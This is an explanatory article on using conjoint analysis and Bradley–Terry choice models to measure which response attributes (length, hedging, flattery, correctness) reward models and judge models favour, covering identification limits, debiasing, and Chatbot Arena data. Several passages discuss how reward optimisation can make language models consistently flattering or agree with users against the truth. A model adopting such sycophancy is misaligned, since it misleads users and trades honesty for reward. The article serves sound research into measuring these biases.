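# Using conjoint analysis to find which response attributes reward models prefer

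## What reward models and conjoint analysis are

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. Conjoint analysis is a much older family of methods, used in psychology and marketing research, for finding out how much each feature of a product or political candidate contributes to people's choices. A researcher shows people options that differ in several features at once, records their choices, and works out each feature's contribution.

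A reward model's score is a single number that combines many factors, and conjoint analysis is a method for separating their contributions. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists what goes into the score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the psychology and culture of the people who supplied the training data. If one response scores 2.1 and another 1.4, the first may have scored higher because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it praised the user's question.

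### Training a reward model

Developers train a reward model on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can often do this reliably even when they could not have written either response. Some developers ask for more detail, as Anthropic did for its early Claude models, where annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option to tie. Lambert notes that in practice almost everyone then reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected response. In mathematics, where a correct solution can be recognised, developers can build the pairs automatically.

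To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaces each strength p with exp(r), where r is an unrestricted score. The formula becomes

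P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% probability of preferring A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

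The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. For each training pair the developer scores both responses to the prompt x and computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points lower. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, so pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses can lower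 the loss, even if no annotator cared about it.

Once trained, the model supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, gives the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the language model being trained, y is a response it writes to the prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

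Rejection sampling is a simpler method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Developers generate perhaps ten to thirty responses per prompt, score them all, and fine-tune the language model on the best. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, where developers can keep either the top response to each prompt or the five highest-scoring responses overall. The second option keeps two responses to the third prompt (scoring 0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting this way can favour easy prompts. Best-of-N sampling involves no fine-tuning. The system generates N responses and gives the user the one with the highest score.

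This kind of selection can turn a slight preference into a consistent behavior. Suppose an opening compliment adds 0.3 to the score of an otherwise identical response. Annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry model would pick the complimentary version about 57% of the time, while best-of-two sampling between those versions would pick it every time.

A judge model does a similar job, but it is a general language model that a developer prompts with instructions, a question and, typically, two responses to compare. One widely used prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, without letting the responses' length or order influence the result. The judge may not follow these instructions, and its verdict may change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the responses. With random sampling, the verdict may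 also differ from run to run. Lambert reports that judge models tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models, though developers use them widely for evaluation and for producing preference data.

### From conjoint measurement to choice experiments

Conjoint analysis takes its name from conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. The theory gives conditions under which a ranking of combinations is enough to put their separate attributes on numerical scales. For example, if someone ranks apartments that differ in rent and distance from work, and the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, we can use it to assign numerical values to both rent and distance. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) called their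 paper a first attempt and counted hundreds of applications since then in business, government and nonprofit institutions.

Early marketing studies had people rate complete product descriptions. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the gradual move to choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people pick one option from a small set. Choosing is closer to real purchasing than rating is, and the choices can be analyzed directly with random utility theory, the standard account of choice in economics.

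*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, explains the method with a 2012 experiment in which 311 Americans chose between hypothetical presidential candidates. The candidates differed in eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and military service. The possible values of an attribute are called levels. Six attributes, such as religion and income, had six levels each, and two, such as military service, had two. A profile is one combination of levels, which here describes one candidate. There were 186,624 possible profiles, and the respondents, who each saw six pairs, saw at most 3,732 of them. Because a survey can't test every profile, the analysis has to estimate what each level contributes to the respondents' choices.

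In a conjoint analysis of a language model's responses, the attributes can be length, hedging, flattery and correctness. Hedging might have two levels, present and absent, and a profile might be "long, hedged, no flattery, correct".

### Part-worths, AMCEs and marginal means

Random utility theory assumes that a respondent's utility for profile j has two parts:

U(j) = V(j) + ε(j), where V(j) = β₁x₁(j) + β₂x₂(j) + …

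The x's record the levels, for instance 1 if a response contains flattery and 0 if it does not. The β's are the part-worths, the amounts that the levels add to the utility. The term ε covers everything the researcher did not record, including plain whim, and the respondent takes the profile with the highest total. If the ε's are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing profile j comes out as the logit formula

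P(j) = exp(V(j)) / Σₖ exp(V(k)),

with the sum running over all the profiles on offer. For two profiles this is σ(V(1) − V(2)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of r.

The usual reward model and the usual choice-based conjoint analysis use the same equation but compute the score in it differently. A conjoint analyst writes V as a short sum over a few named attributes, while a reward model computes r from the entire text using a very large number of parameters, none of them labeled with an attribute such as "hedging". Estimating part-worths for a reward model tests how well a short sum of this kind can approximate r.

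Part-worths depend on the utility model being right. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, as a quantity that would make sense however people reach their decisions. In a study of elections, for example, the effect of income in one contest is the probability that respondents choose a rich candidate over a given opponent, minus the probability that they choose an otherwise identical poor candidate over the same opponent. The AMCE is the average of such differences over all combinations of the remaining attributes, including the opponent's, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Nobody can carry out this calculation directly on human respondents, but randomisation makes it unnecessary. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that when the researcher draws all attributes independently,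 the AMCE is the share of profiles chosen among those with the target level minus the share chosen among those with the reference level.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between automated hiring systems. Offering a human review after a rejection raised the probability that people chose a system by 0.156, which is the AMCE of offering that review.

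The marginal mean is the average outcome for profiles with a given level. In a forced choice between two options, exactly half of all profiles win. Half of the profiles offer the review, so its marginal means must be about 0.58 when it is available and 0.42 when it is not. Marginal means need no reference level, which matters when researchers compare groups. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that differences between groups' AMCEs can change in sign and size with the arbitrary choice of reference level, and recommends marginal means for such comparisons.

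An AMCE is measured in probability and a part-worth in utility, so the two can look quite different for the same attribute. Suppose flattery has a part-worth of 1. Adding it to one of two otherwise equal responses raises that response's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the response already leads by three points of utility, flattery raises its chance only from 95% to 98%. The part-worth is the same in both contests, but the AMCE is an average over such contests, so it depends on which ones the researcher includes.

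The AMCE is also easy to misread. It is not the chance that a flattering response beats an unflattering one, because the opponent in each comparison may also contain flattery. A positive AMCE also does not show that most respondents like the attribute. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues stress in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their intensity, so a minority with strong views can outweigh an indifferent majority. With a single reward model, prompts take the place of voters. If flattery lowers the score by 0.1 points on sixty prompts and raises it by 0.5 on forty, its average effect is +0.14, even though it lowers the score on most prompts.

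### When the respondent is a reward model

Most precautions in a human conjoint study address human limitations, and several are unnecessary with a reward model. Hainmueller and colleagues must assume that earlier tasks do not affect answers to later ones and that a profile's position on the screen does not matter. Both assumptions hold by construction for a standard reward model, which scores each response separately, but not automatically for a judge model that compares two responses side by side. Brauner's survey platform allows at most six attributes because people tire. Reward models do not, so a researcher can score as many texts as the computing budget allows.

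A reward model also gives more information than a human choice, because it scores each profile instead of only showing which one was preferred. The researcher can work out any pairwise choice from these scores. The definitions above also apply to numerical ratings, where the average marginal effect is the average change in score when one attribute changes level. If the attributes contribute additively, the average marginal effect equals the part-worth.

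Perhaps more importantly, the score is repeatable. The same model gives the same text the same score, apart from rounding in the hardware. A researcher studying people can usually observe only one of the possible outcomes of a given choice, and must compare averages across different respondents and tasks. With a reward model, the researcher can write responses to a single prompt that cover all sixteen combinations of four two-level attributes, then measure how each change affects the score for that prompt.

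We do not know how far the result extends beyond the prompts and wordings in the sample. Two hundred prompts with sixteen responses each yield 3,200 scores, but these are not independent observations, because responses to the same prompt have a lot in common. Conjoint analysts have the same problem when each person completes several tasks, so they group the data by respondent when computing standard errors. Here, the data can be grouped by prompt. Scoring the same texts again would add no information, but adding new prompts or new wordings of the same hedge would. Even then, the estimates would describe only one reward model, and a claim about reward models in general needs a sample of models.

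Despite these conveniences, there is a serious complication: each profile has to be written out as a response. Human respondents usually see profiles as tables. The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues read rows such as "Independent bias audit: Available", and changing that cell changed nothing else on the screen. Reward models learn from pairs of written responses, so the score of a table reading "Hedging: present" would be weak evidence of how the model scores an actual hedge. Brauner's platform writes out profiles for human surveys by sending the list of levels to a language model, which returns a description of three to five sentences. The same approach could work for reward models.

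But in prose, unlike in a table, changing one attribute can change others. "The capital is Canberra" has four words, while the hedged version, "I'm not completely sure, but I believe the capital is Canberra", has eleven. Hainmueller and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier survey experiment, whose designers signalled an immigrant's ethnicity by changing face, name and country of origin together. Nobody could tell afterwards which of these had influenced respondents, or whether respondents had inferred something about education or religion. Randomising the instruction to hedge guarantees only that the instruction is independent of the other attributes, and the resulting text may still change in several ways at once.

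### Flattery and agreement with the user

The word "sycophancy" needs particular care in such a design because it covers at least two attributes, flattery and agreement with the user. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney and asks for confirmation. A response that begins "What a thoughtful question!" and then names Canberra flatters the user but contradicts them, while one that says only "Yes, it is Sydney" agrees with the user without flattering them.

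Published studies mean different things by sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studies agreement, meaning responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) groups sycophancy with surface features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and calls it flattery in the title.

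A researcher can add a compliment to almost any response without changing its content. A response can agree with the user only if the user has stated a view, and on a question of fact, agreeing with a mistaken user makes the response wrong. A reward model might give no extra reward for compliments but a good deal for agreement. A single estimate for "sycophancy" would then depend mostly on how many examples of each the researcher happened to include.

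## What preference data can and cannot identify

A researcher can fit part-worths to almost any collection of scores or choices, but the fitted numbers may not measure what their labels suggest. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. If the data don't identify a quantity, collecting more of the same kind doesn't help, and the researcher needs a different kind of data or an added assumption.

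### Attributes left out of the regression

Suppose that, leaving out constants, a reward model's score depends on length L and correctness C:

r = β₁L + β₂C + e,

where e covers everything else and has no correlation with either. A researcher who has recorded length but not correctness fits a line to score and length alone. If correctness rises by d on average with each unit of length in the sample, we can write C = dL + u, with u uncorrelated with L. Substituting this into the first equation gives

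r = (β₁ + β₂d)L + (β₂u + e).

The slope of the fitted line is therefore β₁ + β₂d. The extra term, β₂d, is the omitted-variable bias.

In an invented example, length is measured in hundreds of words and correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The true effect of length is 0.4 points per hundred words, a fully correct response earns 2 points more than a fully wrong one, and correctness rises by 0.3 with each extra hundred words. A researcher who leaves correctness out of the analysis would estimate the length effect as 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0, more than half of which is due to correctness. If the responces came instead from a language model that rambles when it doesn't know the answer, correctness might fall by 0.3 with each extra hundred words. The estimate would then be 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes length. A larger sample from the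 same source would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Measuring correctness and adding it to the regression removes this bias. The same formula gives the bias from any other omitted attribute, such as clarity or the choice of examples, and no researcher can record them all. One could try to solve this by estimating a separate quality term for each response, intended to absorb everything unmeasured so that the length coefficient reflects only length.

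### A free quality term for every response

That way out fails completely if all the data are comparisons, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove for judge models. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add two terms:

log-odds of choosing a over b = θ(a) − θ(b) + c·(x(a) − x(b)) + κ.

Here θ is the quality of each response, x is an attribute such as verbosity (1 for a verbose response, 0 for a terse one), and c is the extra credit the judge gives for the attribute. The last term, κ, is the judge's preference for the response it reads first, which in this case is a.

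For any number δ, we can change the quality of every response i from θ(i) to θ(i) + δx(i) and subtract δ from c without changing the log-odds. For every pair of responses a and b, the quality difference grows by δ·(x(a) − x(b)) and the attribute term shrinks by the same amount. Every value of c therefore fits the data equally well, provided that the qualities shift to match.

For instance, suppose a verbose response has quality 1, a terse one has quality 1.5, and the judge adds one point for verbosity. Ignoring position, the log-odds for the verbose response are 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it wins 62% of the time. If the judge instead adds nothing for verbosity and the verbose response has quality 2, the log-odds are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives the same win rate. The data therefore fit both a biased judge who favours the worse response and a fair judge who favours the better one. Adding a third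 response cannot show which explanation is right, because its quality can also be adjusted to fit either one.

Comparisons identify the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, up to a constant shared by all responses. They also identify κ, as long as the judge sees pairs in both orders. Replacing the choices with exact scores from a reward model would give apparent quality without noise, 2 and 1.5 in the example, but would still not show how much of the 2 is due to verbosity.

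Xu and colleagues say that the mathematics would not surprise a specialist in psychological measurement, where similar results are decades old. They then measured how flat the likelihood is with real judges. Each pool of responses consisted of short overviews of the Moon, assembled from true and false statements, in terse and verbose versions. Four open-weight judge models compared every pair in both orders. For each of a range of values of c, the researchers refitted all the other parameters and calculated the probability of the judge's verdicts under the best fit. They report the log of this probability in nats, so a difference of one nat between two values of c means that the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under one as under the other.

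In all 48 pools, the difference in fit was 0.0000 nats over a range of two units of c. The largest pools had 80 responses and 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but the extra comparisons did not help identify c. An earlier version of the researchers' test mistakenly shifted c without refitting the qualities, which made the fit look worse.

### What the prior decides

Statistical software will still return a value for c, because analysts usually add a prior, a starting assumption that very large coefficients and very large quality differences are unlikely. With bell-shaped priors centred on zero, Xu and colleagues derive the estimate

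ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²),

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of responses, λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the qualities together, and τ is the spread of the prior on c. In their main experiments N is 30, λ is 1, 1/τ² is 0.1, and about half the responses are verbose. The denominator is then about 7.5 + 0.1, so the prior on c hardly matters, and the estimate is almost exactly Cov(φ, x) / Var(x). This is the slope of a line fitted to apparent quality and the attribute.

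The omitted-variable formula applies here too. Since φ = θ + cx, the slope of φ on x equals c plus the increase in true quality per unit of the attribute. In the invented length example, the slope is 1.0, of which 0.4 is the reward for length and 0.6 comes from correctness. Correcting the scores by subtracting 1.0 for each unit of length would remove the unwanted 0.4 but also 0.6 of deserved credit. The quality terms were meant to absorb everything unmeasured, but they have not removed any of the bias. The correction is right only if true quality is uncorrelated with the attribute, and we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether it is.

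Xu and colleagues tested the correction where the assumption holds by design. Each answer contained six statements about the Moon, and its true quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Verbose versions added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content and were assigned independently of quality. The researchers measured the share of the five fully correct answers in each pool of thirty that ranked in the top five. The correction raised this share from 0.50 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gains across five biased but competent judges ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, though only two of these judges had enough pools for a significance test. A simpler method called residualization, which subtracts the part of the score that length predicts, did just as well.

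The same correction does harm when length and quality are correlated. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to have higher ratings, and correcting for length lowered the share of top items found from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, the share fell from 0.58 to 0.52, but this result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 seems to reward detail. In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and the attribute grew, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. That point depended mostly on the size of the judge's bias and the number of responses, so neither figure can be used as a threshold elsewhere.

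### Trusted labels and paired renderings

One way to get the missing information is to add judgments from a source the researcher trusts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark with human-checked answers. In one part of the benchmark, the worse response was designed to be superficially attractive. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response in 40% of those pairs, though the longer response was better in only 13%. A regression trained on the human answers, with length and formatting as inputs, raised agreement with those answers from 58% to 86% on this part and left it almost unchanged on ordinary pairs. Researchers need the human answers to tell how much of the judge's length preference is deserved, because they can't work that out from its verdicts alone.

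Full labelling is expensive, so the researchers also propose a cheaper check. They collect a small set of trusted comparisons, called anchors, and apply the correction only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more anchors, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number of anchors. However, the trials reused 60 pools, so the data are still consistent with an error rate of up to 6% of pools. With 40 anchors, the check approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped. The check shows whether the correction is useful for a given judge and task, but it does not measure c. If the anchors come from a stronger judge model, as Xu and colleagues allow, any length preference it shares with the weaker judge will be mistaken for quality.

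The other remedy is to write the same content at two levels of the attribute. If a terse and a verbose version of one answer share the same quality θ, the log-odds between them are

θ − θ + c·(1 − 0) + κ = c + κ.

Showing each pair in both orders separates out κ, which leaves c. The earlier analysis failed because a difference in quality could offset a change in c. That can't happen here, because the verbose and terse versions have the same quality, θ.

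The same 48 pools now gave information about c, and larger pools gave more: 10.8 nats with 8 pairs of versions, 30.8 with 15, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40. Both analyses used the same judges' verdicts. The researchers only added to the statistical model which responses were versions of each other, and this raised the information from 0.0000 to 172.7 nats.

They describe pairing as restoring identification rather than adding an assumption, which seems slightly too generous, because pairing assumes that the two versions are equally good. Researchers can do something about that assumption, though. It holds almost by definition in the Moon answers, because the added clauses have no content. It is less clear with hedging, since "I think" before a doubtful claim may make the response better. Paired versions can show how much a hedge raises the reward score, but the scores alone can't show whether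 the hedge improved the response enough to justify the increase or whether the increase is a bias.

A conjoint design provides paired versions because the researcher writes the same content with and without flattery, long and short, hedged and unhedged. Comparing two versions cancels everything they have in common, including qualities that nobody thought to measure. Even when profiles do not share content, assigning levels at random makes the attribute independent of quality on average. Random assignment therefore sets d to zero in the omitted-variable formula, a condition that Xu and colleagues had to assume in their prior. Both arguments depend on the written responses differing only as intended, and rewriting is often imperfect.

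Correctness can't cancel in this way, because it is one of the attributes under study and correct and wrong answers necessarily differ in content. The researcher varies it deliberately and estimates its part-worth along with the others. Random assignment then keeps the effect of correctness from biasing the estimate for length, and vice versa.

### Coefficients have no common unit

Choice data don't fix the unit in which utility is measured, even in a perfectly randomised experiment. The probability of choosing A over B is σ(μ(V(A) − V(B))), where V is the utility from the attributes and μ is how consistently someone chooses. As μ approaches zero, choices become coin flips, and as it grows without limit, the option with the higher utility is always chosen. Doubling every part-worth and halving μ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can estimate only the product of μ and each part-worth.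 Analysts set μ to 1 by convention, and the slides of the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* lecture warn that a parameter can exist without being identifiable.

Two judge models can both value full correctness five times as much as an extra hundred words and still have different logit coefficients. A judge that chooses fairly consistently might get 2 for correctness and 0.4 for length, while a noisier one gets 1 and 0.2. Someone who compared only the length coefficients would conclude that the second judge has half the length bias, even though both make the same trade-off. Allison warned sociologists about this mistake in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. It can arise whenever unexplained variation differs between the groups.

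The same thing can happen within one judge when the researcher changes the list of attributes. Suppose the judge's coefficients are 2 for correctness and 0.4 for each hundred words of length, half the responses are correct, and correctness is unrelated to length. A response that is a hundred words longer than its rival then wins about 57% of the time on average, so a regression that omits correctness estimates a length coefficient of 0.28 instead of 0.4. Omitting correctness shrinks every remaining coefficient because it adds to the unexplained variation, even though d is zero and there is no omitted-variable bias of the earlier kind. Mood (2017) traces the problem to this unobserved variation and reports that many social scientists have moved from odds ratios to effects on the probability scale.

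*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports effects as changes in choice probability, using an experiment in which twelve language models picked one of five hotels with randomised attributes. Pooled over the models, a top guest rating raised the probability of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points and a high price lowered it by 30.0. These average marginal component effects (AMCEs) have a clear meaning for each model, but they still depend on how consistently the model chooses. In the two-judge example, an extra hundred words raises a response's chance against an otherwise equal one from 50% to 60% with the first judge and only to 55% with the second.

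Ratios avoid this difficulty because μ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Baig and colleagues use one when they report that the first position in the list was worth about $12 a night. For responses, a researcher could report how many words have the same effect as one corrected error. In their table of judge biases, Xu and colleagues report verbosity coefficients from −0.98 to 1.78, which they consider comparable because the judges saw the same answers under the same prior. The judges may still differ in consistency, however. Dividing each coefficient by the effect of one more true statement on that judge would put them in a common unit.

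Reward scores are safer to compare within one reward model, because the researcher reads them directly instead of estimating them through a choice model. Between reward models, the unit is also arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry loss fits score differences to the log-odds of the annotators' choices, so inconsistent annotators produce a reward model with compressed scores. The unit alone doesn't determine the outcome of language model training either. Doubling both the rewards and the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference copy doubles the objective for every possible language model, so the best one stays the same. A flattery effect of 0.3 points is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with something else from the same reward model, such as its correctness effect or the typical spread of its scores on one prompt.

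Always picking the response with the higher score would make the choices deterministic, which corresponds to an infinite scale parameter μ in the logit model. If the attributes predicted every choice, the logit coefficients would keep growing during estimation and never converge.

### Luce's axiom and near-copies

So far we have assumed that μ is the same for every pair that one judge compares. Choice theorists have long had reasons to doubt this, going back to a rule that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce's choice axiom concerns menus, the sets of options that people choose from. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state it in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, the probability of choosing A from a large menu equals the probability of choosing A from a smaller menu inside it, times the probability that the choice from the large menu falls in the smaller one. The odds between two options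 therefore do not depend on what else is available. The logit formula obeys the axiom, since the odds of A over B are exp(V(A)) / exp(V(B)) whatever the other options are.

Gerard Debreu found the best-known counterexample to Luce's axiom in 1960. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version in which a traveller chooses between a train and buses that differ only in colour. Against any single bus, the train wins 40% of the time. If three buses are available, a traveller who doesn't care about colour still takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20% of the time. Under Luce's axiom, however, the odds of 60 to 40 give each bus a weight of 3 and the train a weight of 2, so with three buses the train's share should fall to 2/11, or 18%. This prediction is wrong because the axiom counts each added bus as a new alternative, even though the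 traveller sees no difference that matters between the buses.

If every menu has only two options, the axiom says nothing. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that another condition, the product rule, takes its place:

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C).

This is the same as requiring the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time.

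The product rule can fail for near-copies too. Suppose the red bus is two minutes faster than the yellow one and otherwise identical. Nearly everyone choosing between the two will take the red bus. But two minutes may hardly matter when the alternative is the train, so people might choose each bus over the train about half the time. The product rule would then imply that people choose the red bus over the yellow one only about half the time.

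### The Chatbot Arena study

Language models come in families of near-copies, which makes it possible to look for this pattern on a large scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models. They multiplied the score difference by a factor k,

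log-odds of i over j = k·(s(i) − s(j)),

and let k vary with how closely the two models are related. Unrelated models have a k of 1. The researchers assigned the family relationships from public names and documentation before using any votes. This step matters because a separate k for every pair would raise an identification problem of its own: the scores and the factors could trade off against each other.

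| Relationship between the two models | k, ties dropped | k, all ties counted | k in a smaller 2025 data set, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

A multiplier (k) of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the much smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. The multipliers stayed above 1 when the researchers separated code from other prompts, gave each model a new score every week, or left out the weeks after a model's launch. The treatment of ties made more difference, because related models tie more often, and counting ties considerably lowers the multiplier for versions of one model.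 That multiplier is also based on only 17 pairs of models.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest an explanation that connects k to the scale problem. Suppose each answer's appeal includes random noise with variance s², and the noise in two answers has correlation ρ. The noise in their difference then has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). When two answers have a lot in common, ρ is high, so most of the noise cancels and the better answer wins more reliably. If the noise is uncorrelated for unrelated models, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47. μ would then be higher for near-copies than for unrelated answers. Consistent with this, votes in the 2025 data were more decisive when two models' answers were more alike in wording. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well.

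The same pattern could also arise if Luce's rule holds on every prompt. Suppose that A scores one point higher than its near-copy A′ on every prompt, while an unrelated response C scores three points above A on half the prompts and three points below it on the other half. If we turn the score differences into probabilities and average them over prompts, A beats C 50% of the time and A′ beats C 45% of the time. The product rule then implies that A beats A′ 55% of the time, but the actual figure is 73%. The comparison between near-copies looks unusually decisive only because we averaged probabilities over different kinds of prompts.

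Chatbot Arena's data can't fully separate these explanations. The effect remained when scores were allowed to vary across 20 prompt topics, but topics are coarse categories. In a separate experiment, four judge models chose among three answers to the same prompt. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two took votes mostly from the copied answer, as in the bus example. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds of choosing the remaining answer over the copied one rose by 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. Within prompts, the average rise was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

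Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model fails in reward-model training, which they offer only as a hypothesis. They tested it on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, many of which paired two samples from the same language model. The multiplier for such pairs was 1.17 in the full data, but 1.02 in the part used for training reward models and 1.08 in the rest. They call the result inconclusive.

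### One score per response

Because a standard reward model scores each response separately, it cannot break the product rule on a single prompt. If we convert its scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds along any chain are

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) = r(A) − r(C).

A reward model gives each response a single score, so the score gap between A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If we always pick the higher-scoring response, A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. Choices computed this way always pass a test of transitivity, so we learn nothing from the test about the people whose preferences trained the reward model. If annotators are more decisive about nearly identical responses, a single score per response can't represent this, and training settles on a compromise between the different kinds of pairs.

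With human votes, or verdicts from a judge model that reads two responses together, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C are not guaranteed to sum to those of A over C. A judge's verdict can depend on the pairing, since the judge may notice that one response lacks a caveat only because the other includes it. Position alone can also make the sum differ from the direct comparison. If the log-odds include a term κ for the response shown first, adding those of A shown before B to those of B shown before C counts κ twice, while the direct comparison of A with C contains it once. In the Moon experiment of Xu and colleagues, κ was −2.40 for the judge DeepSeek-chat, so it would choose the first of two equal answers only about 8% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes κ but not the other effects of reading two responses side by side.

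When two responses differ only in a compliment, people or judge models may notice the compliment more than they would if the responses differed in many ways. A conjoint study that uses such closely matched pairs could therefore estimate a larger effect of flattery. With a reward model, the compliment changes the response's score by the same amount regardless of what the response is compared with. Average score differences also add up along a chain of comparisons, even where average win rates do not.

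## A conjoint design for a reward model, worked through

When nobody controls the length of responses, it is hard to tell whether a reward model is rewarding flattery or length. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, the judge models tended to give longer responses higher sycophancy scores. Across all 1,200 responses, the rank correlation was only 0.18, but it was 0.55 within one category of prompts. The judges may have given higher scores for length itself, or the longer responses may have contained more praise. The audit's data fit both explanations.

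A full factorial design avoids this by including every combination of the attributes equally often. This example has four attributes, each coded 1 when present and 0 when absent: correct (C), long (L), hedged (H) and flattering (F). Every prompt therefore needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the response. Long responses make up half of the versions with flattery and half of those without, and so do correct responses.

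### Writing and checking the sixteen versions

Suppose a prompt asks which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. A researcher can assemble all sixteen versions from a few parts.

| Attribute | Absent (0) | Present (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Oxygen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere." | "Nitrogen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere." |
| Long | No extra sentence | "The atmosphere is the layer of gas that surrounds the planet, and gravity holds it in place." |
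| Hedged | No hedge | "I'm not certain, but I think…" |
| Flattering | No compliment | "That's a really sharp question." |

The wrong answer differs from the correct one by a single word, and the extra sentence is true whichever gas the answer names. The user hasn't stated a view, so agreement with the user isn't a factor in the experiment. Because correctness is one of the attributes, each prompt needs a checkable answer and a believable wrong alternative, so the results won't cover requests for poems or personal advice.

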